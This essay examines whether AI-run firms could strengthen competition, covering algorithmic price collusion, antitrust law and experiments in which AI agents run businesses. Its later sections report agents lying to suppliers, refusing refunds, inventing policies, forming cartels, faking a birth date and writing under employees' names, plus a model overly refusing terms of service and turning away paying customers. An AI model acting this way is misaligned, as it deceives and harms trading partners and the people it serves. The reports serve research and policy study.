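The housing study also shows that counting firms can be misleading. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage market share and adding the results. By this measure, ownership of apartment buildings scored below 80 in each of the cities studied, equivalent to more than 125 owners of equal size. Pricing software scored nearly 3,000 in Seattle, equivalent to just over three firms of equal size. A market of AI-run firms could have the same problem if hundreds of sellers rented the same few models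 and so had only a few ways of setting prices.

### Did newcomers respond?

None of these studies can show whether high margins attracted new competitors. In Germany, most of the stations that adopted the software did so in mid-2017, and margins took about a year to rise. The data in the 2021 draft ended in December 2018, so a new competitor would appear in it only if it had noticed the higher margins, found a site and built a station within about six months.

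The apartment data cover 15 years, which is long enough for developers to respond to higher rents by building more. But the $25 estimate takes the existing buildings as given, so it doesn't measure whether they did. Buildings that used the software tended to be newer than those that didn't. This may mean that newcomers joined the incumbents' pricing system more often than they undercut it, but it could also be that large management companies prefer new buildings.

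The online market is the best place to look for new sellers attracted by higher prices, because opening an online shop is much cheaper than building flats. Musolff's estimates cover prices and do not show whether resetting attracted more sellers. The 11.4 per cent rise came from markets with fewer than six serious competitors, so a few more competitors might have prevented it, unless they used repricing tools that followed the resets.

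There is also little field evidence about LLM agents. *AI and collusion* (2026), a report by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), reviews research on pricing algorithms. The real-market studies it cites, by Assad and Musolff, examined older kinds of software, while the research it cites on LLM pricing agents consists of simulations, including those by Fish and colleagues and by Keppo and colleagues.

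### Why tacit collusion is generally lawful

If newcomers don't undercut colluding firms, customers may need the law to protect them. In the United States, the main antitrust statute, the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Firms that agree to fix prices break this law, even if they leave the enforcement of their agreement to software. But two petrol stations across the road from each other can both keep their prices high without an agreement, because each can see the other's sign.

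Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, trace how US courts came to tolerate collusion without an explicit agreement. In some cases in the 1930s and 1940s, judges found such collusion illegal. More recent decisions have required an explicit agreement, and in 1993 the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful".

Courts had two practical reasons for not treating parallel pricing alone as illegal. A firm that takes its rivals' likely reactions into account may look exactly like one that is colluding, and a judge has no good remedy. In a 1988 case, Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, observed that a court can hardly order a firm to ignore how its competitors will react to its prices. Courts can still infer an illegal agreement from parallel prices, but only with additional evidence, called a "plus factor", that the firms were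 unlikely to have acted independently.

Some lawyers think software weakens both reasons. Long before pricing algorithms existed, the judge Richard Posner and others argued that tacit collusion is an agreement, because a price rise is in effect an offer that rivals accept by raising their own prices. *New Technologies, Old Assumptions* (Fisher, 2026), written for the American Antitrust Institute, revives this argument. The usual reply was that courts could do nothing useful about tacit collusion. Fisher answers that a court can now order firms to stop using a shared algorithm that keeps prices above the competitive level. This remedy wouldn't help where each firm's AI had learned by itself to keep prices high, because there would be no shared algorithm to remove.

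### RealPage and the Las Vegas hotels

Competitors that take advice from the same supplier fall between an open price-fixing agreement and separate sellers watching one another. If they use the supplier to carry out a common plan, lawyers call it a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with the supplier as the hub. These cases are harder to judge because each firm may have a good reason to use the software whatever its rivals do.

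The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024, accusing it of illegally scheming to reduce competition among landlords. RealPage's software used private data about rents and leases from competing landlords, which the department treated as central to the offence. They settled in November 2025, without a fine or an admission of wrongdoing. RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' private data when its software calculates rents, and to train its models on private data only if the data is at least a year old. It also agreed to remove or redesign features that discouraged rent cuts or aligned competitors' rents, and to accept an outside monitor.

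Whether this will lower rents depends on why they rose. Calder-Wang and Kim could not examine the algorithm, and list several possible causes. RealPage might have designed the software to maximise its users' joint profits, or the software might have learned to do so. Or it might have treated each landlord as having no competitors, and so underestimated how many tenants a rent increase would drive away. Software with that flaw could keep recommending high rents without any private data.

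The department settled its case, so the case produced no final ruling on whether such software breaks the law. McQuade (2025), in a note for the *Iowa Law Review*, argues that existing antitrust law deals poorly with RealPage's system and that new legislation is needed. Calder-Wang and Kim report that, as of February 2026, cases by state attorneys general and cases against other suppliers, such as Yardi, were continuing.

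In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, people who had booked hotel rooms in Las Vegas sued several hotel operators and Cendyn, which by then owned Rainmaker's hotel-pricing software. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the case in August 2025. It decided that each hotel's contract to use the software did not by itself restrain competition. The hotels were free to reject the software's recommendations, and the customers did not claim on appeal that the hotels had agreed with one another or that the software passed confidential information between them.

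The ruling binds federal courts only in the western United States, and it still allows cases like RealPage's, where the software used competitors' private data. But it would make it hard to challenge AI-run firms merely for renting the same model, as the sellers in Cao and Hu's analysis did. Such a model could keep the firms' prices aligned without sharing private data between them.

### New laws on shared software

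California changed its antitrust law with AB 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law prohibits using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing anyone to adopt the price it recommends. A common pricing algorithm is a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to recommend or influence prices. People who sue under California's antitrust law also no longer have to allege facts in the complaint that tend to rule out independent action, so more cases should reach the stage where a court can demand internal documents.

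New York's law is narrower but stricter. Since 15 December 2025, landlords there have broken the law if they set rents on the advice of software that combines information from several landlords, and they know or recklessly ignore that it does so. The law treats this as an illegal agreement, so nobody has to prove that the landlords had a common plan. RealPage sued in November 2025 to block the law, arguing that its recommendations are protected speech. San Francisco, Philadelphia and Providence have also banned rent-pricing algorithms, according to the University of Florida's *Data debate*.

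These laws address shared software, which the housing study suggests is a problem. They do much less about separate agents that learn to avoid price wars. If two AI-run firms used different models and only looked at each other's public prices, no one would be combining their data or coercing them, and California's law would still require a court to find an agreement.

Broad bans could also stop software that helps customers. Without such software, landlords might have been slower to cut rents in the 2008 recession. Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, called a ban on competitors using the same supplier's algorithm "extreme and unjustified by the existing evidence". Small firms would probably lose the most from a ban because they depend most on buying pricing software from others. McQuade similarly wants legislation to target only the features that make schemes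 like RealPage's harmful.

### Britain's wider powers

British law also prohibits agreements and other forms of coordination between competitors. In its March 2026 statement, the CMA warned that firms may break this law by exchanging sensitive information indirectly, for example through a supplier's algorithm. A firm could be liable if it could reasonably have expected that a recommendation drew on a competitor's confidential data, even if nobody told it so. The CMA can fine firms up to 10 per cent of their annual turnover and offers rewards of up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels.

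The CMA can also open a market investigation, which examines whether competition in a whole market works properly. It may then be able to remedy coordination between firms without showing that they reached any understanding. This comes closer than US law to dealing with AI sellers that collude by themselves. But the CMA would have to find the problem and choose a remedy that worked, and a market investigation does not punish firms for what they have already earned.

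The March statement explained existing powers and offered guidance but created no new rules. The CMA suggested that firms using LLM pricing tools test how the wording of instructions affects prices and explicitly tell the software not to collude. It was also screening markets for algorithmic collusion, partly with its own AI agents. In Fish and colleagues' experiments, the wording did seem to matter, but the agents priced above the competitive level without any instruction to collude.

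### Testing what an algorithm does

For the law to reach collusion without an agreement, regulators must be able to tell a collusive price from an ordinary high one. They could read the code, since a pricing rule in software can be inspected in a way that a manager's thoughts cannot. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators run the software in simulated markets before firms use it and look for programs that punish price cuts.

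Hartline and colleagues doubt that inspecting a pricing program's code or testing it in simulations is enough. A neural network's code reveals little about how it will behave, and no set of simulations can cover every situation the program might face. A firm could also design software to behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen did with its engines.

One proposal is to test the prices that a pricing algorithm charged in the real market. A seller acting in its own interest shouldn't repeatedly pass up a more profitable price. The algorithm would occasionally try other prices and record the results, and the regulator would then check whether any plausible cost could justify what the seller usually charged.

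For example, suppose two sellers both usually charge 12, and their records suggest the following sales at different prices.

| Price | Seller A's sales | Seller B's sales |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 300 | 300 |
| 12 | 100 | 100 |
| 13 | 80 | 50 |

For either seller, charging 12 is more profitable than charging 11 only if each unit costs more than 10.50 to supply. For seller A, charging 12 is more profitable than charging 13 only if a unit costs less than 8. No cost meets both conditions, so seller A fails the test. For seller B, charging 12 is more profitable than charging 13 if a unit costs less than 11. Any cost between 10.50 and 11 would explain its price, so seller B passes.

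The test's main weakness is that the regulator doesn't know a seller's true cost. In the example, if seller B's cost were 10, it would earn 300 by charging 11 and only 200 by charging 12, but it would still pass. Hartline and colleagues accept this gap because the law does not require sellers to reveal what is in their minds. They suggest a stricter test for sellers that enter their costs into a platform's pricing tool, since the regulator could then check their prices against those figures. AI-run firms might keep similar records, making the stricter test easier to apply more widely.

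The test has the advantage of applying to one seller at a time. A firm can make sure it passes, whatever its rivals do, and the regulator needn't show that anyone communicated. The test also allows prices to rise together for good reasons, so hotels would not fail just because they all charge more on weekdays, when demand is higher.

### Testing why firms adopted it

Harrington's test has the narrower purpose of helping a court decide whether competitors agreed to adopt the same supplier's algorithm. The court would look at how prices change as more of them use it.

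In Harrington's model, a supplier that sells pricing software to firms acting independently has no reason to design it to weaken competition. A firm that didn't buy the software would benefit from its rivals' higher prices without paying for it, so raising prices wouldn't help the supplier sell it. The average price that users charge therefore equals what non-users charge and doesn't change with the number of users. If the firms have agreed to adopt the software together, the supplier acts more like a cartel manager. Users then charge more than non-users on average, and their prices rise as more firms join.

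The housing results look more like the second pattern, since users charged more where more of their neighbours had the same program. But Calder-Wang and Kim warn that cost differences could affect that comparison, and their later test does not show how the coordination arose. The German results also resemble the second pattern, because margins rose only where every station adopted pricing software. However, the same result could also occur if stations adopted the software independently and their algorithms then learned to collude, so Harrington's test would be safer as one piece of evidence among several.

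### Changing when prices can move

All of these approaches target some kind of coordination, but software can raise prices without it. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) argues that a single firm with a superior pricing algorithm can raise prices in a competitive market, as the faster firm did in Brown and MacKay's model. A regulator could control how often or how quickly prices change, whatever the firms' intentions.

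Germany's experience shows that such rules need careful design. Since 1 April 2026, petrol stations there have been allowed to raise their prices only once a day, at noon. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins* (2026) compared margins at about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after the change, and found that margins on petrol rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre. Smaller chains and independent stations raised theirs more than the large chains did, according to a summary by DICE (2026), one of the institutes behind the study.

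One likely reason is that a station that cut its price in the afternoon could not raise it again until noon the next day, which made cutting riskier. A fixed time for increases may also have helped stations raise prices together. The evidence is preliminary, because a war was disrupting fuel markets at the time and every station came under the rule on the same day, which left none for comparison. The effect weakened over time, and the study found no significant effect on diesel. Nearly one station in five had broken the rule by mid-May, as DPA reported in *Nearly one in five German petrol stations breached new pricing rule* (2026).

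The rule also did not protect challengers. Because it limited only price increases, an established station could still match a newcomer's lower price within minutes. Edlin's proposal would instead stop the incumbent from cutting its price for a year or more after a newcomer arrives.

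## Whether AI-run newcomers can enter and win customers

Protecting challengers from an incumbent's price cuts helps customers only if the challengers can find buyers. AI agents can now open a business in days for very little money, but most that researchers have watched closely have struggled to sell enough to cover their costs.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

The most direct test is *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench) from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that puts AI agents in charge of real ventures. In it, AI models think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit from real customers. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three leading models each started five businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 per business. Every business had a bank account, a debit card, web hosting and email, and the models could create more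 agents to help.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Total loss | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,013 | $203 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $89 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,282 | $256 |

All fifteen businesses lost money, even before counting the cost of the computing power that ran the agents. GPT ranked first because it spent little, including just $65 per business on advertising, and a model that spent nothing would have ranked above it. But a challenger that sells nothing puts no pressure on an incumbent, so Claude's results are more useful for judging competition.

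Claude's businesses could find customers but paid too much for them. One sold printed funeral programmes with same-day delivery. It took in $338 from two sales but lost $503, so it must have spent about $841. All twelve sales in the trial came through Google Ads, and Claude turned 1.7 per cent of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4 per cent for a typical human-run business. Eleven sales at that rate imply roughly 650 clicks. At 4 per cent, the same clicks would have brought about 26 sales and $1,640. Claude's businesses spent about $1,710 in total, so they would still have made a small loss even if the extra orders had cost nothing to fulfil.

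The rules made selling harder. Andon Labs barred the agents from contacting potential customers who had not contacted them first. The businesses also had to deliver within 24 hours, give refunds easily and offer something customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot. That last condition excludes much of what AI can produce most cheaply. GPT interpreted the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away people who were ready to pay.

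A 77-hour trial is weak evidence of how these businesses would have done over a year. A new firm spends on advertising early and recovers the money later, from customers who come back or recommend it. None of the fifteen had time to build reviews or repeat business, or to learn much from advertisements that failed. The trial also took place in the weeks before Christmas, when some products sell better than usual and others sell worse. But more time might not have saved them. Claude's businesses each lost about $63 a day on average, and at that rate they would have run out of money in less than two weeks.

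Researchers at Princeton built CEO-Bench, a simulation in which an AI model runs a start-up for 500 days. The Decoder reported that only three models finished with more money than they started with. Some models can therefore keep a simulated company going for over a year, but simulated customers may be easier to win than real ones.

### A shop in the office lunchroom

AI agents have done better where the customers were already there. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop that the AI company ran with Andon Labs in its San Francisco office. In the first phase, a version of Claude called Claudius chose the stock and set the prices. It lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost.

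In the second phase, Claudius ran on newer models and had better tools. For example, it could always see what it had paid for an item and could collect payment before placing an order. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to research a new product's price and delivery time before answering a request for it. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. Some of its apparent generosity to customers had been miscalculation, so a newcomer's low prices may not last once its agents research their costs.

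Anthropic also added an AI chief executive, which helped less. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. An AI-run firm may therefore gain little from having one copy of a model supervise another.

Claudius remained easy to exploit. It was ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. It also offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When Anthropic lent the system to the *Wall Street Journal*, reporters testing it for a story found ways to get free goods. In an ordinary market, customers and rivals could profit from the same tricks.

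AI-run vending improved further after that. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026) summarises Andon Labs' view that by the end of 2025 the best models could run a vending machine at a profit. In June 2026 the company's co-founder, Lukas Petersson, told Fortune (2026) that humans probably couldn't do much better. Petersson has an interest in saying so, but Anthropic's own account also describes improvement.

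These profits are weak evidence that AI-run challengers can displace incumbents. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), its seven machines at the time were in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, and its staff helped with restocking and some ordering for a fee. The agents did not have to find a site or attract passers-by. Many customers were also curious about the experiment. An office vending machine has some of the advantages of an incumbent, because customers have to walk to the nearest alternative.

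### A store and a café with rivals nearby

In April 2026 Andon Labs gave AI agents two harder businesses to run, where customers could easily go elsewhere. Andon Market, a gift and snack shop in San Francisco, is managed by Luna, which runs on Claude. Andon Café in Stockholm is managed by Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Human staff serve the customers in both.

Luna started with $100,000 and had $60,000 left by September, and the shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). At that rate, about $8,000 a month, the money would run out roughly a year after the shop opened, but Andon Labs had signed a three-year lease. The reporter found nobody else in the shop on a sunny weekday afternoon and thought it sold little that people wanted. To buy a can of soda, customers had to pick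 up a telephone and order it from Luna, although a human clerk was standing there.

People still did much of the work in the store managed by Luna, an AI. A clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that "it's almost like I'm running the store" with an AI that has a checklist, but also called Luna a decent manager who was flexible about time off. In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written.

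The café attracted customers at first. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that it took in more than $4,000 in its first two weeks, or almost $300 a day. Mona's purchasing was erratic. It ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When staff objected, it suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded (Andon Labs, quoted in Willison 2026). It also placed ten orders with one supplier within 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees.

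Such mistakes cost little compared with a lack of customers. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days the AI's computing costs matched or exceeded the revenue. Even at $10 a sale, fewer than ten sales would bring in less than $100 a day, about a third of what the café earned at the start. The early customers may have come mainly for the novelty and then returned to their usual cafés.

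Neither business should be judged as a serious attempt to beat the competition. In Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), the shop's lead employee said "we're not pushing sales", because the aim was to see what went right and wrong. Shops and cafés also have high rents and need human staff, so they gain less from cheap AI labour than a software firm would. Andon Labs expects both businesses to become profitable as models improve, but neither has yet given a nearby incumbent much reason to lower its prices.

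### Permission to trade

A newcomer also needs other people to be willing to deal with it. In *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, Bryan (2025) ranks the obstacles to using AI agents from easiest to hardest. The easiest are explaining a task to an agent and making sure it tries to do it. Harder ones are coping with how other agents and people respond, and getting information from colleagues who may prefer to withhold it. The hardest is getting customers, suppliers and regulators to accept the agent.

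Bryan compares AI agents to motor vehicles in 1885. A farmer then could have foreseen driving to market, but the larger gains came from the tractor, which needed new ploughs, bigger farms, grain silos and mechanics. By the same reasoning, the benefits of agents could arrive many years after the abilities do.

The Andon trials contain small examples of this problem. In MMM-Bench, some websites asked for a date of birth to open an account. Gemini twice invented one, while Claude refused because that would have been a false statement about identity. GPT refused to agree to websites' terms of service for its businesses, and it asked people for help 21 times. In Stockholm, Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing department under the names of Andon Labs employees.

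An AI-run firm needs at least one human who can sign forms and answer for what it does, and copying a team of agents doesn't supply one. This adds little to the cost of entry if one founder can sign for a hundred firms, but it could become one of the larger costs if banks and licensing offices want the founder's attention for each firm.

### Firms founded and customers won

If AI has made it much cheaper to start a firm, more people should be starting one. The US Census Bureau's Business Formation Statistics count applications for the tax number that a business needs before it can hire anyone. Applications rose from about 3.5 million in 2019 to 5.4 million in 2021 and stayed above 5 million a year through 2025. The jump came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so generative AI can't have caused it. AI may have helped to keep the number high, but the totals alone don't show how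 much of that is due to AI and how much to other causes, such as the growth of remote work.

Applications are also a poor measure of competition. The bureau regards only about a third of them as likely to lead to a business with employees. Many of the others come from people who are registering a sideline or who never start trading. A firm staffed by AI agents may never hire anybody, so payroll statistics would miss it. Application counts could also overstate the number of distinct competitors, since a founder who registers twenty copies of one business would add twenty applications.

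Figures on AI use don't separate AI-run newcomers from other firms that use AI. In the bureau's regular survey of businesses, roughly one US firm in ten said in the summer of 2025 that it used AI to produce goods or services. An old bakery that writes its menus with a chatbot and a new firm that consists entirely of agents both count as users. The founders Hill interviewed had replaced whole teams with agents, which probably lowered their costs, but they could have done that without taking customers from anyone.

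The number of firms in a market can rise without any change in competitive pressure. Suppose 100 small newcomers together make 2 per cent of sales. If AI doubles their number but their combined share stays the same, each newcomer sells half as much on average and the incumbents have lost no market share. Foster and colleagues could show that new stores changed American retailing in the 1990s because they tracked how much each store sold and which ones closed. Nobody has published a comparable study of AI-run firms, and there may be too few of them to study.

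### What buying agents choose

Customers' AI agents could help newcomers by picking out good offers from unknown firms. In the earlier formula, this would raise q, the number of customers a challenger wins each day. But experiments suggest that agents may not choose this way.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulated a market in which some AI agents shopped on behalf of customers and others represented competing businesses. Each shopping agent searched for suitable businesses, exchanged messages with them, received proposals and paid for one. When the search presented the right businesses, the best models came close to the best possible result for customers. They did much worse as the number of options grew. Every model also strongly tended to accept the first proposal it received, and a fast reply gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of a better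 offer.

This bias weakens the reward for charging less, though it doesn't necessarily favour incumbents, since a newcomer's agents can reply just as fast. In the earlier example with an entry cost of 1,000, the incumbent's safe margin was about 0.07 because a cheaper challenger won 500 units a day. If most buying agents take whichever offer comes first and the challenger wins only 50 units a day, the safe margin rises to 0.67.

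In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues had AI agents shop in a mock online store by looking at its web pages. They randomly varied each product's position, price, rating and labels, so they could tell how each one affected the agents' choices. Agents preferred cheaper and better-rated products, as people do, though price affected some models' choices much more than others'. All the models favoured the top row of the page, but they favoured different columns. They were less likely to choose products labelled as sponsored and more likely to choose those with the platform's endorsement.

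These preferences could make entry harder, because a newcomer has few ratings and no endorsement, and the platform's operator decides what appears in the top row. Newcomers usually get around this by advertising, which produced every sale in MMM-Bench. If buying agents avoid advertised products, newcomers could lose the one method that has worked for them so far. An agent that ignores advertising protects its user from being misled, but it may also be slower to discover a good new firm.

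A newcomer can also reach AI buyers through its product descriptions. In the same study, small changes to a description, written to suit these buyers, could give a product a substantially larger share of sales. The advantage may be brief, because incumbents can rewrite their descriptions too. It also comes from presentation rather than quality, and a dishonest firm could use it as easily as an honest one.

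Both experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and later models may compare more offers before choosing. Developers could also instruct an agent to wait for several proposals. The biases are therefore probably easier to fix in agents than in people, if the agent's supplier wants to fix them.

### Amazon and Perplexity

An unbiased agent does little for shoppers if large platforms can block it. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI search company, is the main test of whether they can. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. The public dispute began in November 2025 (Campbell, 2026, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*). In March 2026, a federal court temporarily barred the assistant from customers' Amazon accounts.

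The Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August. Amazon had relied on a US anti-hacking law that applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the result depended on how the assistant works. Comet runs on the shopper's own computer and loads Amazon's pages as any browser would. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click but never contact Amazon's servers. The judges concluded that it is the shopper who accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. A similar claim under Californian law failed for the same reason.

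The court also thought that a ban "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). Amazon called the assistant "uniquely reckless" and asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The lawsuit continues because the appeals court sent it back to the lower court.

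For now, the ruling helps challengers in the western United States. An agent that can use Amazon for a customer can also compare Amazon's price with a newcomer's on another site. But Amazon can still restrict agents through its terms of service, and the court's reasoning may not protect an agent that visits the shop from its supplier's servers. The ruling also doesn't help a newcomer that sells through Amazon and appears at the bottom of the page.

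### Figures that would settle the question

A fair test would be to give AI agents and human founders the same business ideas and the same amount of money, then follow both for several years. Andon Labs has begun letting outsiders run companies on Pion, its platform for AI-run businesses, so there may soon be enough ventures to try this.

Comparing the survival rates of AI-run and human-run firms would take many more than fifteen firms. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, about a fifth of new businesses close within a year and about half within five. If 80 per cent of the human-run firms and only 70 per cent of the AI-run ones survived the first year, researchers would need about 290 firms in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to count computing costs, which MMM-Bench left out, and the hours people spent helping.

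A newcomer's survival doesn't show that it can win customers from incumbents, because a firm can survive for years by serving customers no incumbent wanted. The table lists what researchers would need to measure and which results would favour the optimistic view.

| Measure | Result that would support stronger competition | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Full cost of entry, including advertising and computing | Falls by a larger factor than incumbents' response lag | Falls for setting up but not for finding customers |
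| Survival after one and five years | Similar to that of human-run firms, without subsidies | Most close when the starting money runs out |
| Newcomers' share of sales | Rises along with their number | Stays flat while their number rises |
| Where newcomers' customers came from | Mostly from incumbents | Mostly people who had not bought the product before |
| Switching by customers with buying agents | They leave sooner after a price rise or a fall in quality | They leave no sooner than customers without agents |

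Switching would be the easiest of these to test by experiment. Researchers could give buying agents to a random half of a large group of shoppers and compare how many in each half leave a seller within a month of a price rise. The agents should come from several suppliers, including shopping platforms, since a platform's agent might steer people back to the same sellers.

Airlines cut fares when Southwest was likely to enter a route, even before it did, so the threat of AI-run newcomers could restrain incumbents' prices even if few newcomers succeeded. To look for this effect, economists could compare products that agents can supply almost entirely on their own, such as translation, with products that still need a factory or a licence. If incumbents' margins fell in the first group before newcomers had won many customers, the threat of entry would be restraining prices. If margins fell only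 after newcomers had taken a sizeable share, customers would have to wait until AI-run firms were as good at winning customers as at entering the market.

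## Whether honest AI-run firms win, and whether replacing a firm changes its conduct

Even if AI-run newcomers learn to win customers, competition will improve conduct only if honest firms can keep up with dishonest ones and customers who switch are treated better. Andon Labs has repeatedly tested whether honest firms can keep up by having AI agents run simulated businesses. Whether switching helps customers depends on how much AI-run firms differ from one another, which is uncertain because many may rent the same few models.

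### A year with a vending machine

Most of the evidence comes from a simulation that Andon Labs describes in *Vending-Bench 2*. An AI agent gets $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and has one simulated year to make money. It searches for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, sets prices and answers complaints. The machine costs $2 a day, and an agent that misses this payment more than ten days in a row has to stop. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent or go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds at any time. The agent is told that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts.

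In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and compete for the same customers. They can email one another, trade goods and send money, but each is scored separately. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, checked stored copies of the instructions and found nothing that encouraged or forbade deception or collusion. However, according to *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's report about its Claude Mythos Preview model, at least one version put pressure on agents by threatening to shut down those that underperformed.

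### Refused refunds and a broken cartel

Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs on *Robber Bots*, a working paper about 20 models that ran these machines alone or in groups of four. According to the Harvard Gazette article *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*, some agents refused refunds by calling defects normal variation, and others invented company policies to avoid handling returns. The agents had to pay for the computing they used, so some stopped weighing each refund request and dismissed most of them, often without reading them properly.

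Three agents formed a cartel called the Bay Street Triumvirate. It broke up when one agent found another undercutting the agreed prices and called this a "declaration of war".

Soltes said the agents' misconduct was clearly deliberate, but Li and colleagues are less certain. They measured how common misconduct was in 2,583 emails between agents from 20 Arena games with 13 models. They counted an email as misconduct if it contained a threat, manipulation, a proposal to collude or a false statement of fact. A language model classified the emails, and a program checked factual statements against the simulator's records.

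By this measure, 12.6 per cent of the emails contained misconduct, and every game had some. About two-thirds of these emails contained false statements and about a fifth involved collusion. The agent's reasoning was available for 218 of them, but it confirmed a bad intention in only 33, mostly cases of collusion. Many of the false statements may have been mistakes. For example, agents made 137 false claims about payments, although they could have checked every one against their bank records.

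The two accounts are compatible, because refusing a refund or joining a cartel is deliberate, while misremembering a payment is a mistake. A trading partner loses the same money either way. But careless mistakes should become rarer as models improve, and there is no similar reason to expect less deliberate cheating.

### Did honesty cost money?

Andon Labs ran new models through the Arena several times in 2026. The table compares a model that finished higher with one that finished lower in the same round. The Opus and Fable models are versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the GPT models are OpenAI's.

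| Month | Finished higher | Conduct | Finished lower | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.5 | No misconduct reported | Opus 4.7 | Lied to suppliers, denied refunds |
| May | Opus 4.7 | As in April, and joined cartels | Opus 4.8 | Joined fewer cartels, no deception found |
| June | GPT-5.5 | Never accepted collusion | Fable 5 | Started cartels, lied to a supplier |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Paid $655 in refunds | Opus 5 | Paid $8.54 in refunds, joined cartels |
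| September | GPT-6 Sol | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for | Opus 5.5 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds |

The better-behaved model finished higher in three of the five comparisons. The April result comes from Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), which relied on a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had an interest in the result. But Andon Labs later confirmed that the prices GPT-5.5 quoted to suppliers were real. More seriously, a GPT model finished higher in every comparison in the table that included one, so the results may reflect those models' business skill rather than their conduct.

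TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 refunded $8.54 across six games. If GPT-5.6 Sol's $655 in refunds covers the same six games, it refunded about $109 a game. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, puts GPT-5.6 Sol's final balance at about $7,400, against $7,000 for Opus 5. On that basis, refunds cost the winner about 1.5 per cent of its final balance, and Opus 5 saved too little by refusing them to change the result.

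Lying to suppliers can save a firm more than refunds cost it. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Opus 5.5 paid $1.35 for a soda, then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00. The new supplier matched the invented price. Saving 35 cents a can would cover a whole game's refunds after about 310 cans. But an honest buyer might also have got a low price from the new supplier by asking.

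GPT-6 Astra is the best evidence that a model can do well without lying. It averaged $15,515 when running a vending machine alone, the highest score at the time, and Andon Labs never caught it in a lie. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows it made the number up. Opus 5, which joined or proposed cartels in all six of its Arena games, averaged $11,182 alone. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken Astra by November with $16,484, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026).

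Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 but earned less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) attributes its poor results to more ordinary failures. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and it often left its machine mostly empty. These failures have little to do with refusing to cheat, so they are weak evidence that honesty lowers earnings, unless the same training made the model both more honest and more trusting.

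Across the twelve models that Li and colleagues could compare, a model's profit when running a machine alone had almost no correlation with how often it misbehaved in the Arena (−0.07). Twelve models are too few to settle the question, since the approximate 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5.

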